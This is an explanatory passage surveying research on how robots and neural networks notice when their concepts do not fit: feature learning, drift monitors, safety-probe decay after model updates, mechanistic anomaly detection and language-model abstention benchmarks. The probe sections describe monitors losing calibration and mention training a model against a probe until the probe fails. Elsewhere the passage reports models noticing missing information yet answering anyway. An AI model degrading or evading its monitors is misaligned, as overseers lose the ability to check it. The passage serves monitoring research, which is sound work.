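The main measure was regret, the difference between the features of the robot's actual motion and those of the ideal one. When the feature was missing, the new method had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), and its weights varied less during learning. When the feature was present, the two methods did about equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but their answers about whether the robot completed the task as they wanted, or understood how they wanted it done,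 did not differ significantly between the methods.

So the method limited the damage from a missing feature without giving the robot the feature. The test was also easier than a real home would be, because Bobu and colleagues had calibrated the method with pushes that corrected the same things as the pushes in the test, cup height and cup angle.

### Slight noise, or a wrong model of the person

Bobu and colleagues say that perhaps the biggest limitation is that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise in the person's input. The route that happened to avoid the laptop is one example. The same mistake can happen with pushes, because their formula measures wasted effort in absolute terms. If the woman in the invented example pushed in the same direction with a tenth of the force, β would be 4, higher than for the push that was about the table. A push that gentle would change the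 weights very little, but the robot could not tell from β alone that it was missing a feature.

Adding features makes it harder for the robot to tell that something is missing, because some combination of many features will fit almost any single push. More varied pushes help, since eventually no single combination will fit them all. But this takes many pushes, and a person may give up first.

The method also can't tell whether low confidence means that the robot lacks a concept or that people don't choose their actions as the noisily rational model assumes. In one test, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, and distance from the table was already on the robot's list of features. By the robot's measure, the best motion was to lower the cup immediately and then slide it along just above the table. Most people lowered it gradually because that felt natural, so their demonstrations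 looked like poor choices. The robot couldn't clearly identify the objective from a single demonstration, but it could from all 12 together.

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) questions other common assumptions about people. Earlier methods assume that people step in only when the robot is about to make a mistake, and that the robot's behavior doesn't affect how large a mistake they tolerate. Some also treat the absence of a correction as approval. A robot that relies on these assumptions could misread an early correction from someone who has learned to expect little of it, even if its list of features were complete.

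### Handing back control

A robot can also use low confidence to decide when to stop helping. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, studied a simulated arm that a person steers while the robot guesses the goal and assists. Their method calculates β for each goal the robot knows and sets the person's share of control from the most likely goal:

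person's share = 1 / β, or 100% if β is below 1

With a β of 4, the person has 25% of the control and the robot has 75%. When no known goal explains the person's steering, β is low and the person has full control.

Other systems base the robot's share of control on the probability of the most likely goal, which causes the same error as showing an airplane to a classifier that only has categories for cats and dogs. Suppose the person's steering has a probability of one in a million under one known goal and one in a billion under the other. Because the probabilities of the known goals must sum to one, the first goal gets 99.9%. When Zurek and colleagues steered toward a goal the robot didn't have, the probability of a wrong goal quickly rose to 1, which would have left the person with no control. Confidence in both known goals, however, stayed low enough that the person kept full control.

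When the robot detects that its confidence is low, it asks for demonstrations, learns a cost function for the new task and adds it to its set of cost functions. In tests with an unknown goal and an unknown pouring task, its confidence in the new task then rose as the person steered, and it began to help. In a user study, the method did better than earlier ones on unknown tasks and still performed well on known ones.

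### Teaching the missing feature

Adding a whole task doesn't tell the robot which feature it lacked. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced a more specific response, in which the robot asks the person to teach it a feature when β falls below a threshold. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues describe the procedure in more detail in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022). The person gives several "feature traces", each time moving the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach "above the laptop", they start with the arm over the laptop and move it outward in different directions.

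A neural network learns to give each state in a trace a higher value than the states after it. A trace of 31 states, the average length in one experiment, provides 465 such comparisons. Training also moves all starting points toward the same high value and all end points toward the same low one. The robot then adds the learned feature to its list and returns to the push it couldn't explain.

Researchers who knew the method could teach simple features, such as distance from the table, with as few as four traces. Twelve other people, all with technical backgrounds, taught three features in a simulator with ten traces each. Their features were much closer in accuracy to the researchers' than to an untrained network's. In three tasks with one feature missing, learning the missing feature first gave objectives that generalized better than learning the whole objective from demonstrations. These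 results do not show how reliably a robot notices that a feature is missing.

The new feature can depend only on what the robot measures, which in these experiments was the positions of its joints and of nearby objects, and the orientation of its hand. Traces could not teach this robot to handle hot cups differently, because it does not measure temperature. Accidental correlations also made it difficult to train on positions and orientations together, so Bobu and colleagues used only one or the other for each feature. Someone therefore had to know in advance what kind of feature was missing.

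Correlations also affect the traces. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that moving an arm away from a laptop also changes its distance from everything else on the table. They propose replaying the same robot motion while the person moves the objects. If moving only the laptop makes the motion acceptable, the person's objection must have been about the laptop.

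In one of their tests, a cup that the robot didn't need to avoid stood next to the laptop. With traces made by moving the robot, none of the models learned that only the laptop mattered, but one came close to the right feature with traces made by moving the laptop. That model used labels such as "open", "fragile" and "hot", along with relations between the robot's hand and each object that the researchers had designed manually. They also made all the traces themselves, so it isn't clear how well other people would do.

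### Features that people forgot to demonstrate

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study features that are on the robot's list but whose importance to the person is unclear from the demonstrations. They look at how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If a person always keeps the cup upright but passes the laptop at very different distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup. The robot says it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

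In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, naming the feature improved the learned objective slightly, by 0.021 on a normalized scale. Asking for more demonstrations without an explanation made it worse by 0.018, and showing people what the robot had learned before asking made it worse by 0.016. But the explanation helped only when the learning algorithm assumed that people had concentrated on the named feature. Without that assumption, the objective got worse even with the explanation. When the algorithm made the assumption in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether the robot could identify that feature itself.

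In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot shows two motions that differ in the unclear feature and asks which one the person prefers. In simulations, the learned objective scored 13% higher after five questions than with the standard way of choosing questions. A wrong diagnosis can do harm because the robot discards what it had correctly learned about a feature until new answers replace it. In the 12-person study of this method, the robot was again given the correct diagnosis.

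Both methods treat the person's objective as a combination of listed features, so the problem they address is closer to label uncertainty than to ontology failure. They may even create ontology failures. To save people from irrelevant questions, the first method has a language model remove features that a "typical human" wouldn't consider necessary, including any whose relevance is unclear. If an owner has an unusual but important wish, the robot could therefore delete the feature it needs to understand that wish. Neither method checks whether the remaining features can explain what the owner does.

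## Monitoring a network's internal representations for drift and anomalies

The robot arm calculated its confidence from a short list of features its designers chose. A large neural network computes thousands of internal features, most of which nobody chose or named. Engineers can still record the values of these features, known as activations, and check whether they look the way they did when the network worked well.

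A change in a network's activations over time is called representation drift, and it has two causes. The network may stay fixed while new kinds of input arrive, such as airplanes sent to a classifier of cats and dogs, in which case its concepts may no longer fit its inputs. Or developers may train the network further, so that the same photograph of a cat produces different activations than it did last month. The concepts may then be fine, but a monitor fitted to the old activations may no longer work. Engineers can separate the two causes if they save the original inputs along with their activations. They run the old inputs through the current network, and if the activations differ from the saved ones, the network has changed.

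### Comparing a window with a reference

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested ways to detect changes in the inputs to a fixed image classifier. Applied to activations, a monitor of this kind works as follows:

1. Run familiar inputs through the network and store their activations as a reference.
2. Collect the activations of recent inputs, such as the last 100, in a window.
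3. Calculate how much the window differs from the reference.
4. Pool the two groups, split them at random many times, and repeat the calculation for each split. The share of random splits that differ at least as much as the real groups is the p-value.
5. Raise an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen level, such as 5%. If nothing has changed, a single test will then raise a false alarm about 5% of the time.

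A common choice for step 3 is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of inputs within each group with their similarity across groups. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) gives this version:

MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the reference − 2 × average similarity between them

similarity of two inputs = e^(−distance² / (2σ²))

The distance is between the two inputs' activations, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows.

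Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs has a single internal feature, which is 2 for pointed shapes and 0 for rounded ones. The reference contains five images with a value of 2 and five with a value of 0. Then ten airplanes arrive, and each gets a value of 2. If σ is 1, two equal values have a similarity of 1, while a 2 and a 0 have a similarity of e^(−2), or about 0.14. The average similarity is 1 within the window, 0.52 within the reference and 0.57 between them:

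MMD² = 1 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.57 = 0.38

There are 184,756 ways to split the 20 values into two groups of ten. Only the 6,006 splits that put all five zeros in the same group give a result this high, so the p-value is about 3% and the monitor raises an alarm.

A detector that judged one image at a time could not have flagged any of these airplanes, because half of the reference images have exactly the same value. The window detects the change because ten such values in a row are unusual, but ten ordinary cats with pointed ears would set off the same alarm. The test detects that the mix of inputs has changed, but this network has no feature that could show whether the new mix includes something outside its categories.

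### Window size and false alarms

Tests for drift miss most changes when run on few inputs. Rabanser and colleagues altered datasets of handwritten digits and small photographs, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. Their best method tested each of the classifier's softmax outputs separately and corrected for the number of tests. It detected 19% of the changes from 10 inputs, 47% from 100 and 79% from 10,000. When a change affected only a tenth of the inputs, the method detected 25% from 100 inputs and 66% from 10,000. A new kind of input that appears rarely could therefore go undetected for a long time.

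Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. A monitor that runs one test a day at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, if the tests are independent. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with census-style records. With 50 records a day, an index popular in industry raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 200 a day, it averaged 1.6 days with false alarms. MMD averaged at most 0.4 days at any batch size, but it also missed almost every change that Singh introduced. Those changes affected only a person's age, one of 14 variables, so the other 13 may have hidden them, much as averaging hid the error in the model car's turning rate. Singh tested raw data, but a monitor of thousands of activations could have the same problem.

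*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports much better results with activations. The study used four classifiers that judge whether a prompt to a language model is harmful. With windows of 100 prompts, MMD detected all 120 simulated changes in the first full window of new prompts. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 10% across the classifiers, though each rate came from only 30 unchanged windows.

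These changes were easy to detect because the reference contained harmless prompts and the new prompts were mostly harmful. The classifiers already had a category for harmful prompts, so their concepts may still have fitted the new inputs. Leong acknowledges that the main experiments measured detection of a constructed change rather than a loss of accuracy.

Leong also monitored the classifiers' output scores with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For one classifier, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless prompts came from a wider range of sources, including code and creative writing. Setting the threshold on this mixed traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. Operators therefore need a reference sample that covers the range of ordinary use. But if they collect it from live traffic, it may already include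 a new kind of input, which the monitor will treat as normal. Balachandran's document detector failed in this way when its reference sample included memos.

### When further training makes a monitor stale

Many developers monitor language models with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Most probes are trained to detect a known category, such as harmful requests, rather than ontology failures. Probes can become unreliable if the model starts to represent inputs differently, and a novelty detector that uses activations would have the same problem.

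Suppose harmful and harmless prompts are 2 units apart along one direction in the activations, and further training rotates that direction by 60 degrees. The groups are still 2 units apart, but a probe along the old direction measures a difference of only 2 × cos 60°, or 1. A newly trained probe could measure the full difference.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how often probes stop working well after a model is updated. Duan trained probes on two language models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts that a model should refuse, then froze the probes and ran 2,520 tests across 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. After LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, the AUROC fell that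 much in 43% of tests, and in 54% when LoRA was applied to a quantized model. About one fine-tuned case in seven ended with an AUROC below 0.70. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for the refusal probes.

In most cases the signal had moved rather than disappeared. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, although Duan counted a case as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or its AUROC rose above 0.70.

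Other results vary on how well probes work after a model changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes kept a similar AUROC on later versions of four model families, even though the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. In the example above, a rotation of 35 degrees would leave 82% of the difference. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell steadily from 0.864 to 0.714 as a model learned to code through reinforcement learning. Refitting the probe raised the final score only to 0.792, so about half of the loss remained. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning degraded probes less when they described each input by its similarity to a set of reference examples. *Alignment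 via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that training a model against a frozen probe can also shift the model's representations until the probe fails.

### A stable AUROC with a useless threshold

A monitor can start raising many more false alarms without any loss of AUROC. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and an operator sets the threshold to flag 1% of them. If an update adds 1 to every prompt's score, the prompts' ranking stays the same, and so does the AUROC. But at the same threshold, the monitor now flags about 9% of harmless prompts.

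In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) ran 18 tests of frozen guardrail probes across 16 public updates to language models. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after Mistral-7B's developers trained the base model to follow instructions, although the AUROC fell by only 0.006. The probe also caught 79% of harmful prompts, up from 40%, but if 1 prompt in 1,000 were harmful, the share of flags that were correct would fall from about 4% to 0.5%. After another update, false alarms almost disappeared, but the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%.

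Fine-tuning can quickly make alarm thresholds unreliable. After only 25 steps, the false-alarm rate in the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target when fine-tuning on safety data and 1.6 times when fine-tuning on general instructions.

Measuring how far the representation has moved isn't enough to identify the harmful updates. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, false alarms roughly tripled, even though a standard measure of similarity between old and new activations never fell below 0.993 in any layer (1 means no difference). Such measures can also give very different results. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) compared 23 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and for the Llama family two measures of the change differed by a factor of about five. In nine of their tests, Shire and Kim also fitted probes to many layers, which gave them 156 cases. A general drift test on the probes'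 scores flagged 97% of the cases in which the update had damaged the threshold, but also 46% of those in which it hadn't. A check that estimated the false-alarm rate directly flagged 92% of the damaged cases and 10% of the others.

The simplest repair worked best. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold, which brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02% in all nine tests. Mapping new activations onto old ones, as Duan did, preserved the AUROC, but with one common way of fitting the map, the false-alarm rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 of their tests.

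### Detecting an unusual reason for an answer

Drift tests compare groups of inputs, while mechanistic anomaly detection looks for individual cases in which a model arrives at its output in an unusual way. In the vault example, an AI might predict that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond is there, or because someone has tampered with the camera. The prediction is the same, but the AI may compute it differently. Paul Christiano proposed in 2022 that a detector could flag such differences without anyone having to understand them.

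Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of texts and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly if a prompt contained the name Alice, and to use a faulty rule that was right only some of the time if it contained the name Bob.

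In an earlier version of this test, a detector could succeed just by reacting to the name, so Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for each role. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with the 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones. Detection was usually harder with the extra names.

They tried several kinds of internal features:

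- The activations themselves.
- Attribution, an estimate of how much the answer would change if they altered parts of the network.
- The effect of such alterations on a probe that predicts the model's answer.
- The outputs of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

They scored these features with several methods, including the Mahalanobis distance and a measure of how isolated an input is compared with its neighbors.

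No detector worked across all models and tasks. Among detectors that had seen only trusted examples, the best average AUROC was 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. For detectors that could also use unlabeled test data, the best averages were 0.94 and 0.79. Arithmetic was easy, and some detectors separated the two roles perfectly. On questions about city populations, the average AUROC across all detectors was 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, even though Llama had learned to behave differently for the two roles. Most detectors based on activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks, so trying more of them added little. Attribution gave a somewhat different signal, but simply combining it with activations didn't help.

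The detectors worked about as well on questions where the faulty rule gave the right answer as on questions where the two roles disagreed. For one Mistral detector, the AUROC was 0.84 on the first kind and 0.81 on the second. Mechanistic anomaly detection should do this, because it aims to detect an unusual process even when the answer looks normal. The result also means that a flag is not evidence of a wrong answer. Both roles were part of the models' training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a detector would respond to a situation that the model has no concept for.

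### Unusual scans and wrong diagnoses

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, measured whether detecting unusual inputs also helps to detect mistakes. They trained networks to make diagnoses from skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound scans without written annotations, then tested 16 detectors on images that did contain rulers or annotations. Twelve detectors used the network's output, and four used its internal features. The table gives the results for one type of network, with one output-based detector (the highest softmax probability) and one feature-based detector (the Mahalanobis distance).

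| Images | Detector | AUROC for unusual images | AUROC for wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Softmax probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Skin | Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Breast | Softmax probability | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Breast | Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.53 |

The internal features were much better for finding unusual images but worse for finding wrong diagnoses, and on the breast scans they were barely better than guessing.

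To find out why, Anthony and Kamnitsas edited the ruler or annotation out of each of the 478 images and compared the network's diagnoses before and after. These objects sometimes made the network more confident, possibly because they resembled patterns that accompanied a diagnosis in training. Some diagnoses were correct only when the object was present. Those diagnoses would count as successes in a test of accuracy, although they could become wrong if rulers began to appear with different conditions.

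Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both types of detector, one after the other. In their tests, this let fewer unusual images through and made the remaining diagnoses more accurate, but it also rejected more images. The combination could still miss ontology failure. The first detector flagged covariate shift, such as a ruler next to a mole, which doesn't change what the mole is. The second mostly measured label uncertainty. Both would miss a scan of an unknown disease if it looked ordinary and got a confident diagnosis.

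### Why drift and concept failure come apart

A network's representations can change while its concepts still fit. Rabanser and colleagues showed a classifier a set of objects photographed from new angles. Their test detected the change, but the classifier was just as accurate as before. The test even found a difference between the standard training and test images of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy went up after a large shift in census data.

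Concepts can also fail while the representations stay the same, as when a concept shift changes only the correct labels. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) used simulated survey data in which the link between having a condition that interferes with work and getting treatment gradually weakened. The classifier became much less precise, but three families of standard monitors gave no reliable alarm. New kinds of things can be just as hard to detect if a network represents them like familiar ones, as a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks did when Li and colleagues showed it dogs.

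Drift can still be useful evidence in a narrow setting. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a study of tissue images in which larger shifts in a network's activations were associated with worse performance. The strength of this relationship depended on the layer, network, data and measure of shift, so a hospital would have to check that it holds for its own system.

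Checking whether a change is harmful requires some labels, but perhaps not many. Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, picked the inputs it most confidently identified as new, and compared the original classifier's answers on them with the true labels. This separated harmful changes from harmless ones using labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the inputs. If labelers can also answer "none of these", the same check could reveal an ontology failure.

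## Experiments on language models asked questions that do not fit

A language model replies in words, so it can object that a question rests on a mistake even if nobody planned for that reply, whereas a labeler can answer "none of these" only if the form offers that choice. How often models object depends heavily on what is wrong with the question.

### What can be wrong with a question

Abstention means declining to answer a question or saying that it can't be answered as posed. It is the right response to at least four kinds of problem, only some of which are ontology failures.

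| Problem | Example | Is it an ontology failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown fact | Who was mayor of a certain small town in 1911? | No. The question makes sense, but the model doesn't know the answer. |
| Missing information | How much of a drug should a dog get at 5 mg per kg, if nobody gives its weight? | Usually not. The model has a concept of weight but lacks the value. |
| False premise | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? | Sometimes. The premise may be a simple factual error, or it may rely on a category that nothing belongs to. |
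| Ill-defined term | What is (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3, if nobody says what ⊗ does? | This comes closest, because no known concept gives the question a meaning. |

The questions about the dog and the leopards come from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), and the one with the undefined operator comes from *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The categories overlap. A definition of ⊗ would make the last question answerable, so it could also be called a case of missing information.

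In all of these examples, the question contains the bad concept, and the test's author knew what was wrong with it. A model's own concepts are harder to test. An 18th-century chemist might have asked how much phlogiston a candle gives off as it burns. A current model can reply that phlogiston doesn't exist, because its training text includes later chemistry. A model trained only on books from 1750 would probably have given an estimate, and examiners of the time would have accepted it. Experiments with flawed questions test whether a model rejects a bad concept supplied by a user, which is probably easier than noticing that one of its own is bad.

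A prompt can give a model separate replies for nonsense questions and for meaningful questions it can't answer. In an early test of GPT-3, the computer scientist Ernest Davis instructed it to use one reply for nonsense and "I don't know" for meaningful questions it couldn't answer. He also tried some of the questions with an older prompt that offered only the reply for nonsense. GPT-3 still rejected the questions it had labeled nonsense, but it gave wrong answers to the ones it had previously answered with "I don't know".

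### AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets and tests models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the datasets into six types: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. They made three of the datasets by taking math and science problems and deleting everything before the final question. The benchmark also includes answerable questions, so that a model can't do well by declining every question.

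A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. Its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The definition of abstention was broad enough to include replies such as "Leopards don't have wings" and answers with clear caveats. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Recall was almost perfect on one set of questions about unknowable things, but close to zero on medical questions from which the researchers had removed all details about the patient. Scale hardly helped, as average recall was about the same for Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Models that were more accurate on answerable questions were better at abstaining on grade-school math problems, but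 worse at abstaining on questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training two models for reasoning made their abstention 24% worse on average. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers often train them with rewards for correct final answers. Abstention was worse even in math and science, where the reasoning models were more accurate than the ordinary models they were built from. Letting them reason for longer raised accuracy further, but abstention stayed the same or declined. Results for o1, another reasoning model, were mixed.

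Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the reward is responsible. The developers of Tülu 3 published a copy of their model after each stage of training, and its abstention got worse in the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. That makes sense if every training problem has an answer, because the model is then never rewarded for saying there is none. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved recall without much loss of precision, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt it fixes the underlying problem.

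Later models show the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary counterparts. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary models were generally better at abstaining.

### Results for newer models

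BullshitBench comes closest to testing ill-fitting concepts. Arena, which publishes comparisons of AI models, describes it as 100 nonsense questions that use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. An invented example in the same style is "How should we correct a company's debt ratio for the viscosity of its contracts?" Three language models graded the replies. Across 88 model configurations, the share of replies that clearly rejected the question ranged from 2% to 91%. Among the newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91%, Qwen 3.5 scored 78%, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored 48%.

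Larger models tended to do better, unlike in AbstentionBench, but there were big exceptions, such as DeepSeek V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters and scored only 13%. In several model families, turning on extended reasoning lowered the score. Arena concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense, but that scale or reasoning doesn't automatically produce this ability.

The scores have a serious weakness. All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. The top-scoring model was also one of the three judges.

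*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes the kind of control that BullshitBench lacks. Its 194 multiple-choice questions, based on Arctic research papers, each have two versions. One offers the right answer, three wrong ones and an option to abstain. The other replaces the right answer with a fourth wrong one, which is like showing an airplane to a classifier of cats and dogs that also has an output for "neither".

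Eight recent models from the Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT families answered both versions three times. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the change was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Astra abstained on 63.0% of questions when the right answer was there and on 74.1% when it wasn't. If both versions were equally common, only 74.1 / (63.0 + 74.1), or 54%, of its abstentions would be justified, compared with 50% if it abstained at random.

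Lack of knowledge may explain much of this. A model that hasn't learned what a paper found can't detect that the finding is missing from the list. Isolating the effect of ill-fitting options would require using only questions that the model answers correctly without a list.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience to measure how models respond when they don't know the answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guesses, out of those it fails to answer correctly. In October 2026, the firm reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that answered 60% of the questions correctly would give about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions at a rate of 59%, and fewer than two at a rate of 4%.

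A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. On one version of the firm's ranking, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%. These figures also measure how models handle missing facts rather than concepts that don't fit. The questions make sense and have answers, so a model could always decline when it lacked a fact and still accept the premise of a question about phlogiston.

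A model's caution also seems to depend on the test. An Astra model abstained more than any other model on the Arctic questions, which offered abstention as an option, but an Astra model guessed on most of the facts it didn't know in AA-Omniscience. The Astra versions and settings may have differed between the two tests.

### Doubting an answer and doubting a question

A model that abstains when it has low confidence in its answer may still miss many unanswerable questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using a simple classifier trained on measures of confidence taken from the probabilities that a model gave to the words of its answer. The classifier separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but its AUROC for separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones was only 0.54 to 0.67.

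A probe on the models' activations did far better, at 0.97 to 0.99, but the test was too easy. The unanswerable questions were often philosophical, and a classifier that looked only at which words a question contained reached 0.87. Wagner therefore turned to real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. The results on these were much lower:

| Signal | AUROC for detecting false assumptions |
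|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.50–0.58 |
| Words in the question | 0.59 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Trained probe on activations | 0.69–0.73 |

The models answered questions with false assumptions about as confidently as sound questions. Their activations contained some information about the false assumptions, but it hardly affected their confidence. Confidence helps to tell whether an answer is right when the question has a right answer, so using it to detect false assumptions again confuses label uncertainty with ontology failure.

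A model told to check premises challenged sound ones as well as false ones, with 57% false challenges. When Wagner gave this instruction only for questions that the probe had flagged, the precision of the challenges tripled. The models tested are small by current standards, and larger ones may be better at judging premises when asked.

### Noticing a problem and answering anyway

Reasoning models often write down an objection in their reasoning but leave it out of their final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found expressions of doubt in the reasoning of models that then gave a definite answer. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured detection and abstention separately. They used a language model to judge whether the reasoning mentioned that information was missing, and another check to determine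 whether the final reply abstained.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected the problem in 45.3% of under-specified questions but abstained on only 18.6%. Gu and colleagues also compared a broader set of open and closed models, which they call frontier models. Abstention rates ranged from 18.6% to 41.4%, although all the models did well on solvable questions. The lowest rate is the same as that of the DeepSeek model, which has only 14 billion parameters and was far from the frontier by May 2026.

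Liu and colleagues describe two ways in which models fail on unanswerable math problems. Some invent the missing detail, such as a handling charge of $9.99 that the problem never mentions. Others keep reasoning until they reach the length limit, even after recognizing that they can't solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning and asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models often explained it correctly. But the question reveals that the problem is unanswerable, so these explanations may overstate what the models had noticed on their own. Probes give better evidence, and by the end of the reasoning, most of them could distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy.

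Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models tended to first mention missing information early, within about the first quarter of their reasoning, and then kept reasoning. They also gave similar questions to people. The 83 participants whose responses they analyzed spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models wrote at least as much on the unanswerable ones, and probably more.

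### Making models act on what they notice

Liu and colleagues' method leaves the model unchanged and runs a probe on its activations at the end of each segment of reasoning. If the probe gives a high enough probability that the question is unanswerable, the method inserts a warning that information may be missing, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if so, and encourages the model to stop early. On one set of math problems, abstention rose from 16.9% to 60.9% for the weakest of five models and from 54.2% to 78.2% for the strongest. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points.

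Gu and colleagues used training instead. Their method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model begin with a verdict on whether the question is answerable. If the verdict is no, it must stop reasoning and abstain. The model first learns this format from 1,091 examples and then trains by reinforcement learning. It earns points for following the format and for acting on its verdict, plus a task reward:

| Question | Abstains | Answers correctly | Answers incorrectly |
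|---|---|---|---|
| Information is missing | +1 | – | 0 |
| Question is complete | −1 | +1 | 0 |

This reward makes it unprofitable to abstain on everything. Let q be the probability that information is missing and a the chance of answering correctly if it isn't. Abstaining earns q − (1 − q) on average, and answering earns (1 − q)a. Ignoring a small adjustment for length, abstaining pays only if

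q > (1 + a) / (2 + a)

A model that solves 90% of complete problems should therefore abstain only when it is at least 66% sure that something is missing.

The next table compares Judge-Then-Solve with reinforcement learning on the task reward alone and with prompting the model to check for missing information.

| Model and method | Noticed the problem | Abstained | Correct on complete questions |
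|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| With prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| With task reward alone | 64.7% | 52.7% | 90.3% |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| With prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| With task reward alone | 69.4% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

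Judge-Then-Solve nearly eliminated the gap between noticing a problem and abstaining, partly because its format requires the model to stop after a negative verdict. Noticing the problem is harder to train. Qwen noticed it no more often with Judge-Then-Solve than with a prompt, and still missed it in more than a quarter of the under-specified questions.

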